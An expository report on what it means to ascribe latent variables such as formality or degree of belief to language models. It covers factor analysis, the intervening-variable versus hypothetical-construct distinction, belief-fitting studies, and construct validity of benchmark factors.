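# Latent variables in language models: descriptions of behaviour and claims about internal mechanisms

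## What can be meant by saying a language model has a latent variable?

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers do not observe directly but posit to explain patterns in what they do observe. The standard examples are intelligence and extraversion, which psychologists infer from answers to test questions. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. They describe a model as having some degree of belief in a claim, or as writing with some degree of formality, and assign that degree a number. Sometimes the number only describes the text the model produces, but sometimes researchers mean that the network contains such a quantity and computes with it, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

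Suppose a person chats with a model for twenty turns, and a researcher rates the formality of each of the model's replies on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the researcher can predict from a reply's rating alone how many contractions it contains, how long its sentences are, whether it has emoji and how it signs off.

Ratings like these are easy to get. For *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations whose tone shifts between turns, researchers had a language model label where the tone changed and in which direction, then compared its labels with the majority vote of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.888 for the change and 0.930 for the direction. This agreement is about the tone of the text, and doesn't show whether the model has a formality variable.

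### What the network computes

A language model is a function from text to probabilities. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes how the function computes the probabilities. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100 at the time of the survey. Each layer mixes information between tokens and transforms the result. A last step turns the final vectors into probabilities. The numbers at the inner layers are called *activations*, and for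 a given network, the input text determines them.

Researchers can study such a system without looking at its activations. The studies that Chang and Bergen survey treat models as "black box functions". In this report, the *interaction level* is the level of prompts, replies and turns, described without reference to the network's inner workings. A *behavioural latent variable* is a latent variable that a researcher fits only to inputs and outputs at that level.

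### Three readings of one number

On the weakest reading, the formality number summarises many features of the replies in a single value, and it does this well if it predicts those features. A transcript typed by people could have the same numbers for the same reasons.

A researcher can make the stronger claim that formality is a real property of the system, though nobody knows where it resides. On this view, the property makes the contractions, sentence lengths and emoji vary together, and the ratings measure it imperfectly. If so, a rating can be wrong, features that nobody has measured yet should vary with the property, and a prompt that changes it should change all these features at once. The property might sit in one place in the network, be spread across it, or arise from many separate habits that happen to respond to the same cues.

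On the strongest reading, formality is an *internal variable*, meaning a specified function of the activations, $z = g(h)$, that later computation uses. Here $h$ stands for the activations at a stated layer and token. Anyone who makes this claim has to say what $g$ is and accept that the claim fails if changing $z$ has no effect downstream.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, found evidence for something close to this when they looked for informal register inside Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian around words with both a literal and a slang sense ("sick" for ill, "sick" for excellent), so that the register could not be identified from the word alone. They ran the activations at each such word through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned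 set, here of 131,072. They scored each direction by the share of slang uses in which it was active minus the share of literal uses, then took the 100 highest-scoring directions in each language. Nine directions at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 were on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 directions and never exceeded 7. They also report that steering the model with the shared directions shifted the formality of its output, even in six languages not used in the search.

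That goes well beyond a summary, but it does not yet identify the number in the example. The search concerned slang senses of single words, and extending the result to the formality of whole replies over twenty turns needs separate evidence. Kialy and colleagues also did not find a single "slang neuron". One of the cleanest directions was right 96.6% of the time when it was active, but it was active on only 24% of the slang tokens. An internal variable may well be a function of many activations.

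Whether evidence can settle such questions depends on *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and some stated assumptions determine it, up to a stated set of alternatives that the evidence cannot distinguish. Some differences between alternatives don't matter, such as whether the scale runs to 1 or 100, or whether it measures formality or informality. But it matters a great deal whether there are in fact two variables, politeness and avoidance of slang, that happened to vary together in the sampled conversations. Machine-learning standards for identifiability can be strict. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) requires a guarantee, component by component, that the concepts a method discovers are equivalent to the true latent variables.

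### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists had this argument in the 1940s about the behaviour of rats. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained that their colleagues used "intervening variable" for two different kinds of concept. They proposed keeping that term for concepts like the electrical resistance of a wire. To state the resistance is only to state how much current a given voltage will produce. They proposed the term *hypothetical construct* for concepts like the electron. Physicists suppose that electrons exist, and claims about electrons mean more than the observations that support them.

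Their worked example was "habit strength", from the learning theorist Clark Hull:

$${}_SH_R = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\,e^{-jt}\,e^{-ut'}\,(1-e^{-iN}).$$

Here $w$ is the amount of reward, $t$ its delay, $t'$ the time gap between stimulus and response, and $N$ the number of rewarded trials. An experimenter can measure all four. On this definition, to say that habit strength exists is only to say that the strength of the animal's response depends on the four quantities as the equation states. One could also group the factors differently and name the groups. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen equivalent sets of intervening variables. All of them multiply out to the same function, so no experiment could favour one over another, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

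If habit strength also means some state of the rat's nervous system, the theory could be false even if the equation fits perfectly. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this addition "surplus meaning", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Similarly, one can derive that pressure times volume is constant from the hypothesis that a gas consists of small colliding particles, but one cannot derive the hypothesis from that law.

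A formality score defined as a weighted average of text features is an intervening variable. On the two stronger readings, a latent variable is a hypothetical construct. The internal variable has more surplus meaning than the other because it is also said to have a specific location in the model.

MacCorquodale and Meehl objected to sliding into hypothetical constructs unannounced, not to the constructs themselves. Their example was Freud's libido, which is introduced as a general name for sexual needs but is described some pages later as flowing, being dammed up and returning to earlier channels. The nervous system has no channels that would carry such a flow. Researchers can easily make the same shift with a language model. They may define "formality" as an average of ratings in the methods section, then claim in the discussion that it suppresses the model's jokes. In 1948, MacCorquodale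 and Meehl proposed that a hypothetical construct should be compatible with what is known at the next level down. For psychologists, meeting this requirement mostly depended on future neurophysiology. Researchers can already record every activation in an open model, so they have much less excuse for leaving the question of compatibility open.

Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, applies the distinction to language models. He argues that if "reasoning" means a score on reasoning tests, then reasoning cannot explain the score, any more than resistance explains a voltage drop. That seems right. He also argues that, since we know how these models were built and trained, it would take extraordinary evidence to show that they contain deeper cognitive processes. This is less convincing, because we cannot tell from the training objective which intermediate quantities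 the trained network computes without examining the network itself.

### Realism about latent variables

In 2003 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, asked what psychologists commit themselves to when they fit a latent variable model at all. Such a model posits a variable $\theta$ that makes the observed items statistically independent once its value is given:

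$$P(x_1, \dots, x_k \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i \mid \theta).$$

In the example, the $x_i$ are contractions, sentence length and the rest, and $\theta$ is formality. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish the *formal* latent variable, which is the symbol $\theta$, from the *operational* one, which is the score a researcher calculates from the data. The score itself is not latent, and they argue that treating it as an estimate requires believing that there is something to estimate.

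They give two main reasons for thinking that the variable is more than the score. First, if it were only the score, a test with items a and b and a test with items b and c would measure different variables by definition, and adaptive tests could not place people who answered different questions on one scale, as they now do. Second, a researcher can be mistaken about a person's position on a variable only if the person has a position on it.

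The direction of dependence also matters. In a *reflective* model the variable produces the indicators, as dominance leads people to agree with statements about liking power. In a *formative* model the indicators make up the variable, as income, education and neighbourhood make up socioeconomic status, so a pay rise raises status rather than resulting from it. Borsboom (2006) makes the same point about principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums along which data vary most. The observed scores determine each component, so the component cannot cause them. A formality number obtained from principal component analysis is therefore a summary of the observed scores, even if it is called a latent variable.

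The realist argument concerns what a modeller assumes, and Borsboom and colleagues are clear that a good fit does not prove the assumption true. They cite a demonstration that coin tosses, scored as if they were answers to test items, fit a standard test model perfectly. They also note that the five factors of personality psychology and a typology with six kinds of people would produce identical covariances. A researcher who wants only a summary can still accept a model that fits the observations without asking whether it is true. Borsboom and colleagues find that position awkward but do not claim to have refuted it. Psychologists have not settled the matter since. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a post on a researcher's blog, complains that a prominent personality psychologist had recently compared latent variables to the Easter bunny.

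The point in the 2003 article that bears most on language models is that a factor that explains how people differ need not operate within any one of them. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which each person had a different internal structure, yet a model with only one or two factors fitted the population very well. They conclude that a latent variable can be real as a property of a population and absent from its members. Weinberger disagrees, holding that a latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the individual. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2017) is a reply to Weinberger.

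A formality factor fitted to replies from fifty different language models describes how the models differ, and it may correspond to nothing in any of them. Researchers can test whether a formality variable also holds within a single model by questioning it repeatedly, starting a new conversation each time. Psychologists cannot do the same with a person, because they would have to erase the person's memory between rounds. Even if the variable holds within a single model, the test does not locate it in the model's activations.

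### Other uses of "latent"

Some uses of "latent" in machine learning have little to do with the statistical one. *The Latent Space* (2026) defines its subject as the family of spaces in which a model's hidden states lie, as opposed to the explicit space of tokens. "Latent" there means "not written out as text". Anyone with access to the network can read the hidden states exactly, so they are not latent in the statistical sense. Interpretability researchers also call the units of an SAE "latents", though these too are calculated values.

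"Latent space" can also refer to a representation of a model's outputs, which is easy to mistake for a representation of its internal states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, plot debates between models as paths through a "latent space". The coordinates come from a separate network that turns each finished reply into a list of 384 numbers, using nothing from inside the debating models.

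This text keeps *latent variable* for the statistical sense and uses *activations*, *SAE units* and *internal variable* for things inside the network.

### Whose variable is it?

Even at the interaction level, the formality in the example may not belong to the model. *LikeBench* (2025), which tests how likable a model's replies are, scores Formality Matching from 1 to 5. A user writes that they have just watched a comedy, "lmao". A reply that opens "I understand you enjoyed watching" and goes on to the film's director and year gets a 2, because it is too stiff for this user. The same reply could score higher with a film student, so the score measures a relation between the reply and the user.

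Simple measures of style have a similar problem, because models pick up the style of whoever they are talking to. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in existing human dialogues, and measured how close each reply came to the turn before it. They scored length as $1 - |a-b|/(a+b)$, so a 10-word reply to a 30-word turn scores 0.5. In 62.5% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than the original human replies did. Instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, generally matched their partner's style less closely than models with only basic training. So part of what looks like a model's own style comes from its partner, by an amount that depends on the model.

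Ko and Geiping's debates show that a model's style can depend on both the model and its partner. When a model debated a copy of itself for twenty turns, it ended in a region of style characteristic of that model, and the regions of different models stayed apart. When two different models debated, their endpoints shifted towards each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku shifted its partners' endpoints strongly while its own moved little, and GPT-4.1 nano's endpoint moved easily. Their notation is worth copying because the subscript includes everything the value depends on. They write $m_{A|B,k}$ for the endpoint of model $A$ when it debates model $B$ on topic $k$.

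A claim about formality should do the same. The formality of a given turn depends on the model, the prompt and the user together. We can attribute to the model alone only a disposition, meaning the way its formality varies with prompts and users, or an average over a stated range of conversations. Similarly, the function $g$ is part of the network, but the value of $z$ also depends on the text so far. In the basic set-up described above, only that text carries over from one reply to the next. If formality holds steady for twenty turns, the transcript may be keeping it steady, with the network recomputing it from that text for each reply.

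## How is a latent variable fitted to behaviour alone?

Suppose that nobody has rated the formality of the chatbot's replies. A researcher has only some measured features of each reply, such as its sentence length and its number of emoji, and wants to work back to a number that accounts for them. Psychologists use factor analysis for this. Its simplest form is the linear factor model, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, discusses as a way to analyse the benchmark scores of language models:

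$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is a list of $p$ measured features of one reply, and $f$ is a list of $k$ latent variables, or *factors*, where $k$ is smaller than $p$. $L$ is a table with $p$ rows and $k$ columns. Each entry, called a *loading*, is the change in one feature when one factor rises by one unit. The last term, $e$, contains one error per feature, which covers whatever the factors leave out. The researcher observes $x$ for many replies and has to estimate everything on the right-hand side.

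A latent variable can be fitted to behaviour alone because a factor that affects several features makes them correlate. Suppose there is one factor, the factor and the features all have variance 1, and the errors are independent of the factor and of each other. The correlation between features $i$ and $j$ is then $L_iL_j$, where $L_i$ is the loading of feature $i$. Suppose also that the use of full forms ("do not" for "don't") correlates at 0.56 with sentence length and at 0.48 with the absence of emoji, and that sentence length and the absence of emoji correlate at 0.42. The squared loading of full forms is then $0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for sentence length and 0.6 for the absence of emoji. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, which leaves none to test the model. With four features, there are six correlations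 but only four loadings. The model then requires, for example, that $r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$, and real data can violate this requirement.

In an *exploratory* analysis, the researcher lets the data determine every loading. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance, for example because emoji use should be unrelated to a factor for technical vocabulary. An exploratory analysis with two or more factors has no unique solution, since rotating the factors gives different ones that fit equally well.

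A good fit to the correlations doesn't show that the factor has any effects. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) derives a further check. Suppose a prompt asks for a formal tone and affects the features only by raising the factor by $\Delta$. The average of feature $i$ then rises by $L_i\Delta$, so the features must shift in proportion to their loadings. With the loadings above, if such a prompt raises full forms by 0.40 standard deviations, it must raise sentence length by 0.35 and the absence of emoji by 0.30. If the emoji vanish but the sentences don't get longer, the prompt cannot be acting through this factor alone.

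A latent variable fitted to the scores of many language models describes differences between those models. To fit one to a single model, researchers need many observations of that model. Kearns describes a factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2023) of the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks. It found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, and Kearns warns that factors of this kind can be proxies for model size.

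### A degree of belief as a latent variable

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected such observations for belief. In one case, a 70-year-old man has a body mass index of 24.4 and reports neither diabetes nor high blood pressure, and the unknown is whether he has chronic kidney disease. They asked a language model sixteen questions about him, such as how likely the disease is, whether a doctor should screen him, and whether to accept a bet that he has it. They then tested whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers, predicts the others.

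They call this number $z$ and interpret it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient has the disease. It is a behavioural latent variable, not the internal variable $z = g(h)$ introduced above. They assume that the beliefs $z_i$ for the different cases $i$ follow a distribution $P$, whose shape depends on parameters $\eta$. Given the belief, the probability of a whole set of sixteen answers is a product with one term per question:

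$$F_1(a_{i,1} \mid z_i) \times F_2(a_{i,2} \mid z_i) \times \cdots \times F_{16}(a_{i,16} \mid z_i).$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the answer to question $j$, and the *response function* $F_j$ converts a belief into a probability for each possible answer. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once $z_i$ is known, as in the psychological test models that Borsboom and colleagues discuss.

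For a yes-or-no decision, where $a = 1$ means yes, the response function is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is 0 for a probability of one half, positive above that and negative below. Suppose a question has $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 2$, and a patient has $z = 0.7$. The logit of 0.7 is about 0.85, so the right-hand side is $-1 + 2 \times 0.85 \approx 0.69$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.67 that the model answers yes. The decision threshold is the belief at which yes and no are equally likely. Here, that is where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta = 0.5$, or $z \approx 0.62$. The slope $\beta$ determines how sharply the answers change around the threshold. With $\alpha = -5$ and $\beta = 10$, the threshold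 is the same, but the probability of a yes at $z = 0.7$ rises to 0.97.

When the question asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the answer follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$a \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi\big).$$

This distribution has mean $z$, and its spread shrinks as $\phi$ grows. If $z = 0.7$ and $\phi = 20$, the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1.

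This assumption also sets the scale. With the yes-or-no answers alone, doubling every $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ and halving every $\beta$ would leave all predictions unchanged. A belief of 0.7 means "70%" only because it is tied to the stated probabilities. If a language model systematically overstated its probabilities, the fitted $z$ would be too high by the same amount, and the error would not be detectable from the fit.

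### Why the response functions need limits

Without limits on the response functions, a single number can reproduce any behaviour. For example, a model's answers to thirteen yes-or-no questions can be written as the decimal 0.1011001110100, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If each response function $F_j$ returns the $j$th digit after the decimal point, this "belief" predicts all thirteen answers perfectly, even if the model chose them at random.

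Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, did the same with whole datasets. He converted 50 data points into 8 binary digits each and joined them into one number of 400 binary digits, or about 120 decimal ones. A simple rule then recovers the points one at a time by shifting the digits. He also gives a smooth formula,

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\big(2^{x\tau} \arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\big),$$

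which draws animals or plays a recording of "Hello world" depending on the value of the one parameter $\alpha$ (here $x$ is the position of a data point and $\tau$ sets the precision). The parameter merely stores the data, so Boué expects it to predict nothing new, and he confirms this on a time series.

A hidden variable that merely records the answers satisfies the assumption of independence given $z$. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that for any set of two-valued variables with a joint distribution, there is a hidden variable that makes them independent once its value is known. Their construction gives every combination of answers its own value of the hidden variable, so thirteen yes-or-no questions would need 8,192 values. Knowing which value occurred means knowing every answer, so no answer adds information about another. Suppes and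 Zanotti call the variable artificial and think that this severely limits its scientific interest. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) repeats a similar warning from the statisticians Holland and Rosenbaum that no data can refute a model whose latent variable has a finite but large enough number of levels.

The usual remedy is to require monotonicity, which means that a higher $z$ never makes a yes less likely on any question. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, proved that this condition, together with a single latent variable and independence, implies a strong form of positive association among the answers, which researchers can look for in data. The digit-reading functions violate monotonicity, since most digits flip back and forth as the number grows. Monotonicity can exclude nearly every combination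 of answers when thresholds are sharp. If each of the thirteen decisions switched from no to yes at one exact value of $z$, the thresholds would divide the scale into at most fourteen intervals, so at most fourteen of the 8,192 combinations could occur. Logit functions rise gradually and allow every combination, but steep slopes make most of them very improbable.

Smolin and Wilder have a more specific reason for monotonicity, from decision theory. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent must choose if it roughly maximises expected utility, with some noise, based on a belief about an unknown state. The case description affects the agent's expected utilities only through the belief, so once the belief is known, the agent's action should carry no further information about the true state. As a given state becomes more probable, the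 agent's choices should also shift towards the actions that are better in that state. For a yes-or-no decision, this is monotonicity.

In this derivation, Yamin and colleagues let utility depend on the action and the true state but not on the case description. Otherwise, one could rationalise any behaviour without any beliefs by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did on each description and 0 to everything else. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, an essay on the same programme, Wilder accepts more generally that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can account for anything. He thinks attributing a belief requires some standard for what a rational agent with that belief would do. Interpretationists in philosophy define belief in much the same way.

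### The test

Smolin and Wilder ran the test in three domains, with 500 cases in each. The medical cases are patient profiles from a United States health survey. The social cases come from Werewolf, a game in which players have hidden roles and try to work out who is a werewolf. The unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the scientific domain, the language model reads the materials of a survey experiment and judges whether condition A produced a higher average outcome than condition B.

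Three of the sixteen questions in each domain ask for a likelihood, given as a number, a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for decisions. One asks directly, for example, whether to screen the patient. The other twelve present four decision problems in three framings each. In the patient example, one framing is an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least $t$. Another gives the cost of missing a sick patient as $r$ times that of screening a healthy one. The third offers a bet that wins $r$ points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point if he is not. The bet is worth taking if $pr - (1-p) \geq 0$, that is, if the probability $p$ of disease is at least $1/(r+1)$. Minimising expected cost gives the same rule. The four problems set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of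 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and fitted each model separately in each domain. For every training case they calculated the probability of the sixteen observed answers, averaged over all possible beliefs:

$$\int_0^1 P(z;\eta) \prod_{j=1}^{16} \Pr(a_{ij} \mid z)\, dz.$$

They chose the parameters that made the training answers as a whole most probable. On new cases, about a fifth of the total, they hid either all the decisions or all three likelihood answers, inferred $z$ from the rest, and predicted what they had hidden.

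In a toy example, suppose $z$ can only be 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, and the language model answers yes to the question with $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 2$. A yes has probability 0.67 if $z$ is 0.7 and only 0.06 if it is 0.3, so by Bayes' rule the probability that $z$ is 0.7 rises from 0.50 to 0.91. A yes to the steeper question, with $\alpha = -5$ and $\beta = 10$, has probability 0.97 if $z$ is 0.7 and almost zero if it is 0.3. The first answer therefore raises the predicted probability of a yes to the steeper question from just under one half to about $0.91 \times 0.97$, or 0.89.

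### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder score the predictions in two ways. The *concordance index* is the share of pairs of cases with different answers to a question that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For highly capable language models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and $R^2$ was between 60% and 90%. Scores generally followed capability, and less capable models scored much lower. In these models, the probability of a yes rose with $z$, but only weakly and noisily. The most capable models came close to switching from no to yes at a sharp threshold in $z$.

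A more demanding test is whether the fit transfers to questions or domains that it has never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate parameters for each decision with a single pair and entered the threshold $\tau_j$ that the prompt implies:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\big].$$

They fitted this to two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is the study's best evidence that $z$ should be treated as more than a convenient average. An observer who had learned such a model's habits only from its decisions about kidney patients and werewolves could predict its bets on survey experiments from its other decisions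 about those experiments. For weaker models the predictions became much less accurate, so an observer would need to learn their habits separately in each setting.

Smolin and Wilder also tested two more flexible versions of the fit. One let each response function bend at seven points instead of following the logit formula, and the other gave each case two latent numbers instead of one. Neither produced a detectable, systematic improvement in the predictions across the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is evidence against a more complicated pattern hidden by the simple formula, but it is weaker evidence about how many beliefs a language model has. All sixteen questions about a case concern the same event, and twelve of them spell out a decision problem that depends on its probability, so there is little left for a second number to explain.

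For the best models, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the stated numerical probability alone and still obtained over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above chance, that they got from all the other answers together. Yamin and colleagues had found that models' decisions in medical diagnosis carried some information about the true diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, though little for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder ran a version of that check on the fitted $z$ and found that, for highly capable models, the leftover information was below 5% on average, relative to how common the event was.

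The fitted thresholds also distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. A language model might give a probability of 40% and then refuse a bet that is worth taking at anything above 33.3%. That could mean that no common belief connects the two answers, or that one does but the model applies a stricter threshold to bets. Smolin and Wilder often found the second kind in the weaker models, whose answers varied with $z$ in all framings but often required a higher $z$ for a yes in the bet framing than under an equivalent instruction. Such differences largely disappeared in the strongest model, whose thresholds came closest to the instructed ones. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related study, which found that language models tend to revert to their own preferences when users specify different ones.

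Behavioural fits can also predict well when the latent quantity isn't a belief. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two profiles with graded attributes. They fitted a behavioural model to the choices to find which attribute best explained each choice, and the fitted model predicted held-out choices well.

### As if from one belief

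Smolin and Wilder have therefore shown that capable models' answers to questions of this kind can be predicted as if they came from one degree of belief. Their method cannot determine whether anything in the network corresponds to that degree of belief. The network might compute a probability of kidney disease once, in its activations, and use it for every question. It might instead process screening questions and bets separately, with answers that agree because both depend on age and diabetes in the same way. The common number could also be in the text, since all sixteen prompts ask for reasoning before the answer. A capable model can write "perhaps 10%" in its reasoning and compare that with the threshold in the prompt.

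Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They present the behavioural result as a complement to research on activations, because it specifies the behaviour whose mechanism researchers would like to find. Interpretability researchers can compare the fitted $z$ for each of several hundred cases with candidate variables in the network.

Behaviour can also reveal less than the network contains. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text. Using the model's activations from before it began to reason, their decoder placed it within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time, in states not seen in training. Yet the model's moves were often poor. In three failures they describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen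 direction and moved that way anyway. Someone who fitted a belief about walls to those three moves alone would conclude that the model had missed the wall.

### Which entity holds the belief?

So far, each $z$ has been fitted to one language model and one case. But a model that reasons at length about the same patient twice may reach different conclusions, and then it is unclear whether to attribute a belief to the model or to each *instance*, meaning the model together with the text in its context. Smolin and Wilder tested this by branching. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, considering how likely the event was without having to commit to a number. From each passage of reasoning, they then sampled five separate numerical probabilities, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

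The passage of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance among the answers to a case (an intraclass correlation of around 0.5). If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same passage would be no more alike than answers that followed different passages.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled twenty passages per case and asked all sixteen questions after each passage. They inferred $z$ from the likelihood answers to predict the decisions, and from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. Responses to a different passage about the same case still typically gave useful predictions, so instances of one model tend to share beliefs. Responses to the same passage generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better.

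Both attributions are therefore legitimate, but they refer to different quantities. Using subscripts as Ko and Geiping do, one could write $z_{m,i}$ for model $m$'s belief about case $i$ and $z_{m,i,r}$ for its belief after reasoning $r$. In the main study, the model reasoned afresh for each question, so the fitted number is closer to $z_{m,i}$, and differences in reasoning appear as noise in the answers.

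*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that beliefs elicited in different conversations frequently broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. Within a single dialogue, the stronger models' answers mostly followed the rules, perhaps because their earlier answers were in the context. These violations are compatible with a good one-number fit, since Smolin and Wilder's model allows every answer to be noisy and only requires the answers to move together. A good fit also doesn't imply that the beliefs are accurate. In the same study, models that answered without first reasoning failed to update their probabilities correctly on new evidence.

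The branching result also affects where to look for a belief inside the network. When five answers branch from the same passage and question, the text and activations up to that point are identical. The other half of the variance comes from tokens the model samples afterwards, so a researcher looking for the belief behind a particular answer has to specify the token at which to look.

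## When does a behavioural latent variable deserve its name?

The name a researcher gives a latent variable usually implies more than the fit shows. Decision theory supports calling Smolin and Wilder's number a degree of belief, because it explains why a degree of belief should predict bets. Most fitted factors have no such theory to support their names. If long sentences, full forms and the absence of emoji load on one factor, a researcher may call it "formality", but "seriousness" and "distance from the user" would fit the loadings just as well.

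*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. Meehl, who had helped to distinguish intervening variables from hypothetical constructs in 1948, argued with Cronbach in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to observable things and to other constructs. For formality, one might expect the score to be higher for a job application than for a text to a friend, to rise when the model is told to sound official, and to have little to do with whether the reply is factually correct. If one of these expectations fails, the score may be a poor measure, the theory of formality may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty. If a researcher states no expectations, no result could show that the name is wrong.

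*Convergent* evidence is agreement between measures that should measure the same thing. In an example from Kearns, a language model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on another. *Discriminant* evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different things. If mathematics scores correlate as highly with history trivia scores as with each other, the mathematics scores may not reflect anything specific to mathematics. *Predictive* evidence is success at forecasting data not used in the fit, such as the replies in next week's conversations.

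Convergent evidence can mislead without discriminant evidence. Suppose two people's formality ratings correlate at 0.80, but each person's ratings also correlate at 0.85 with the length of the reply. Both people may be responding to length rather than formality. A shared method can also mislead, since two sets of ratings produced by one language model may agree because of its rating habits.

### Capabilities inferred from benchmarks

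Benchmark results raise this problem on a large scale, because researchers often treat a score on reasoning tasks as a measure of reasoning ability. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose creators picked tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. For some pairs of tasks, the correlation reflected how similar the tasks were, as one would hope. Two tasks that involve recalling attributes from lists correlated at 0.93, while judging sports sentences and solving puzzles about liars correlated at only 0.11. But the average correlation was 0.64, so a model that was good at one task tended to be good at most of them.

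One possible reason is model size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts, the average correlation fell to 0.48. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and parameter count accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size, and suspects the same of the "Artificial General Ability" from Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of 591 models. Ilić and Gignac had first tried to sort the benchmarks by a theory of human cognitive abilities, but could not get an acceptable fit.

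Kearns goes too far in calling the general factor illusory. Age accounts for much of the variation in children's vocabulary, but a vocabulary test doesn't measure age. Larger models may really be better at many things, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that models of the same size also differ in some general way.

Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which the factors depend on parameter count and a task's score rises with the factors along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model, three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The third loads on tasks such as tracking shuffled objects, and only the largest models score highly on it. The curve seems to be responsible for this change, because when Kearns kept it but left out parameter count, the factors had a similar structure and accounted for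 41%, 37% and 14%. So the number of "capabilities" a researcher finds can depend on an assumption about how ability translates into scores.

Kearns also left out each task in turn, estimated capabilities from the other eighteen, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task.

| Predictor | Average squared error, top fifth of scores |
|---|---|
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |
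| Principal components of the other tasks | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

Both methods that used the other tasks beat parameter count on all nineteen, further evidence that the factors reflect more than size. The structured model beat principal components on twelve, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task accounts for about 70% of that difference. These results support the claim that models have general strengths that carry over to new tasks, but they give little reason to prefer one list of named capabilities over another.

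### Human questionnaires

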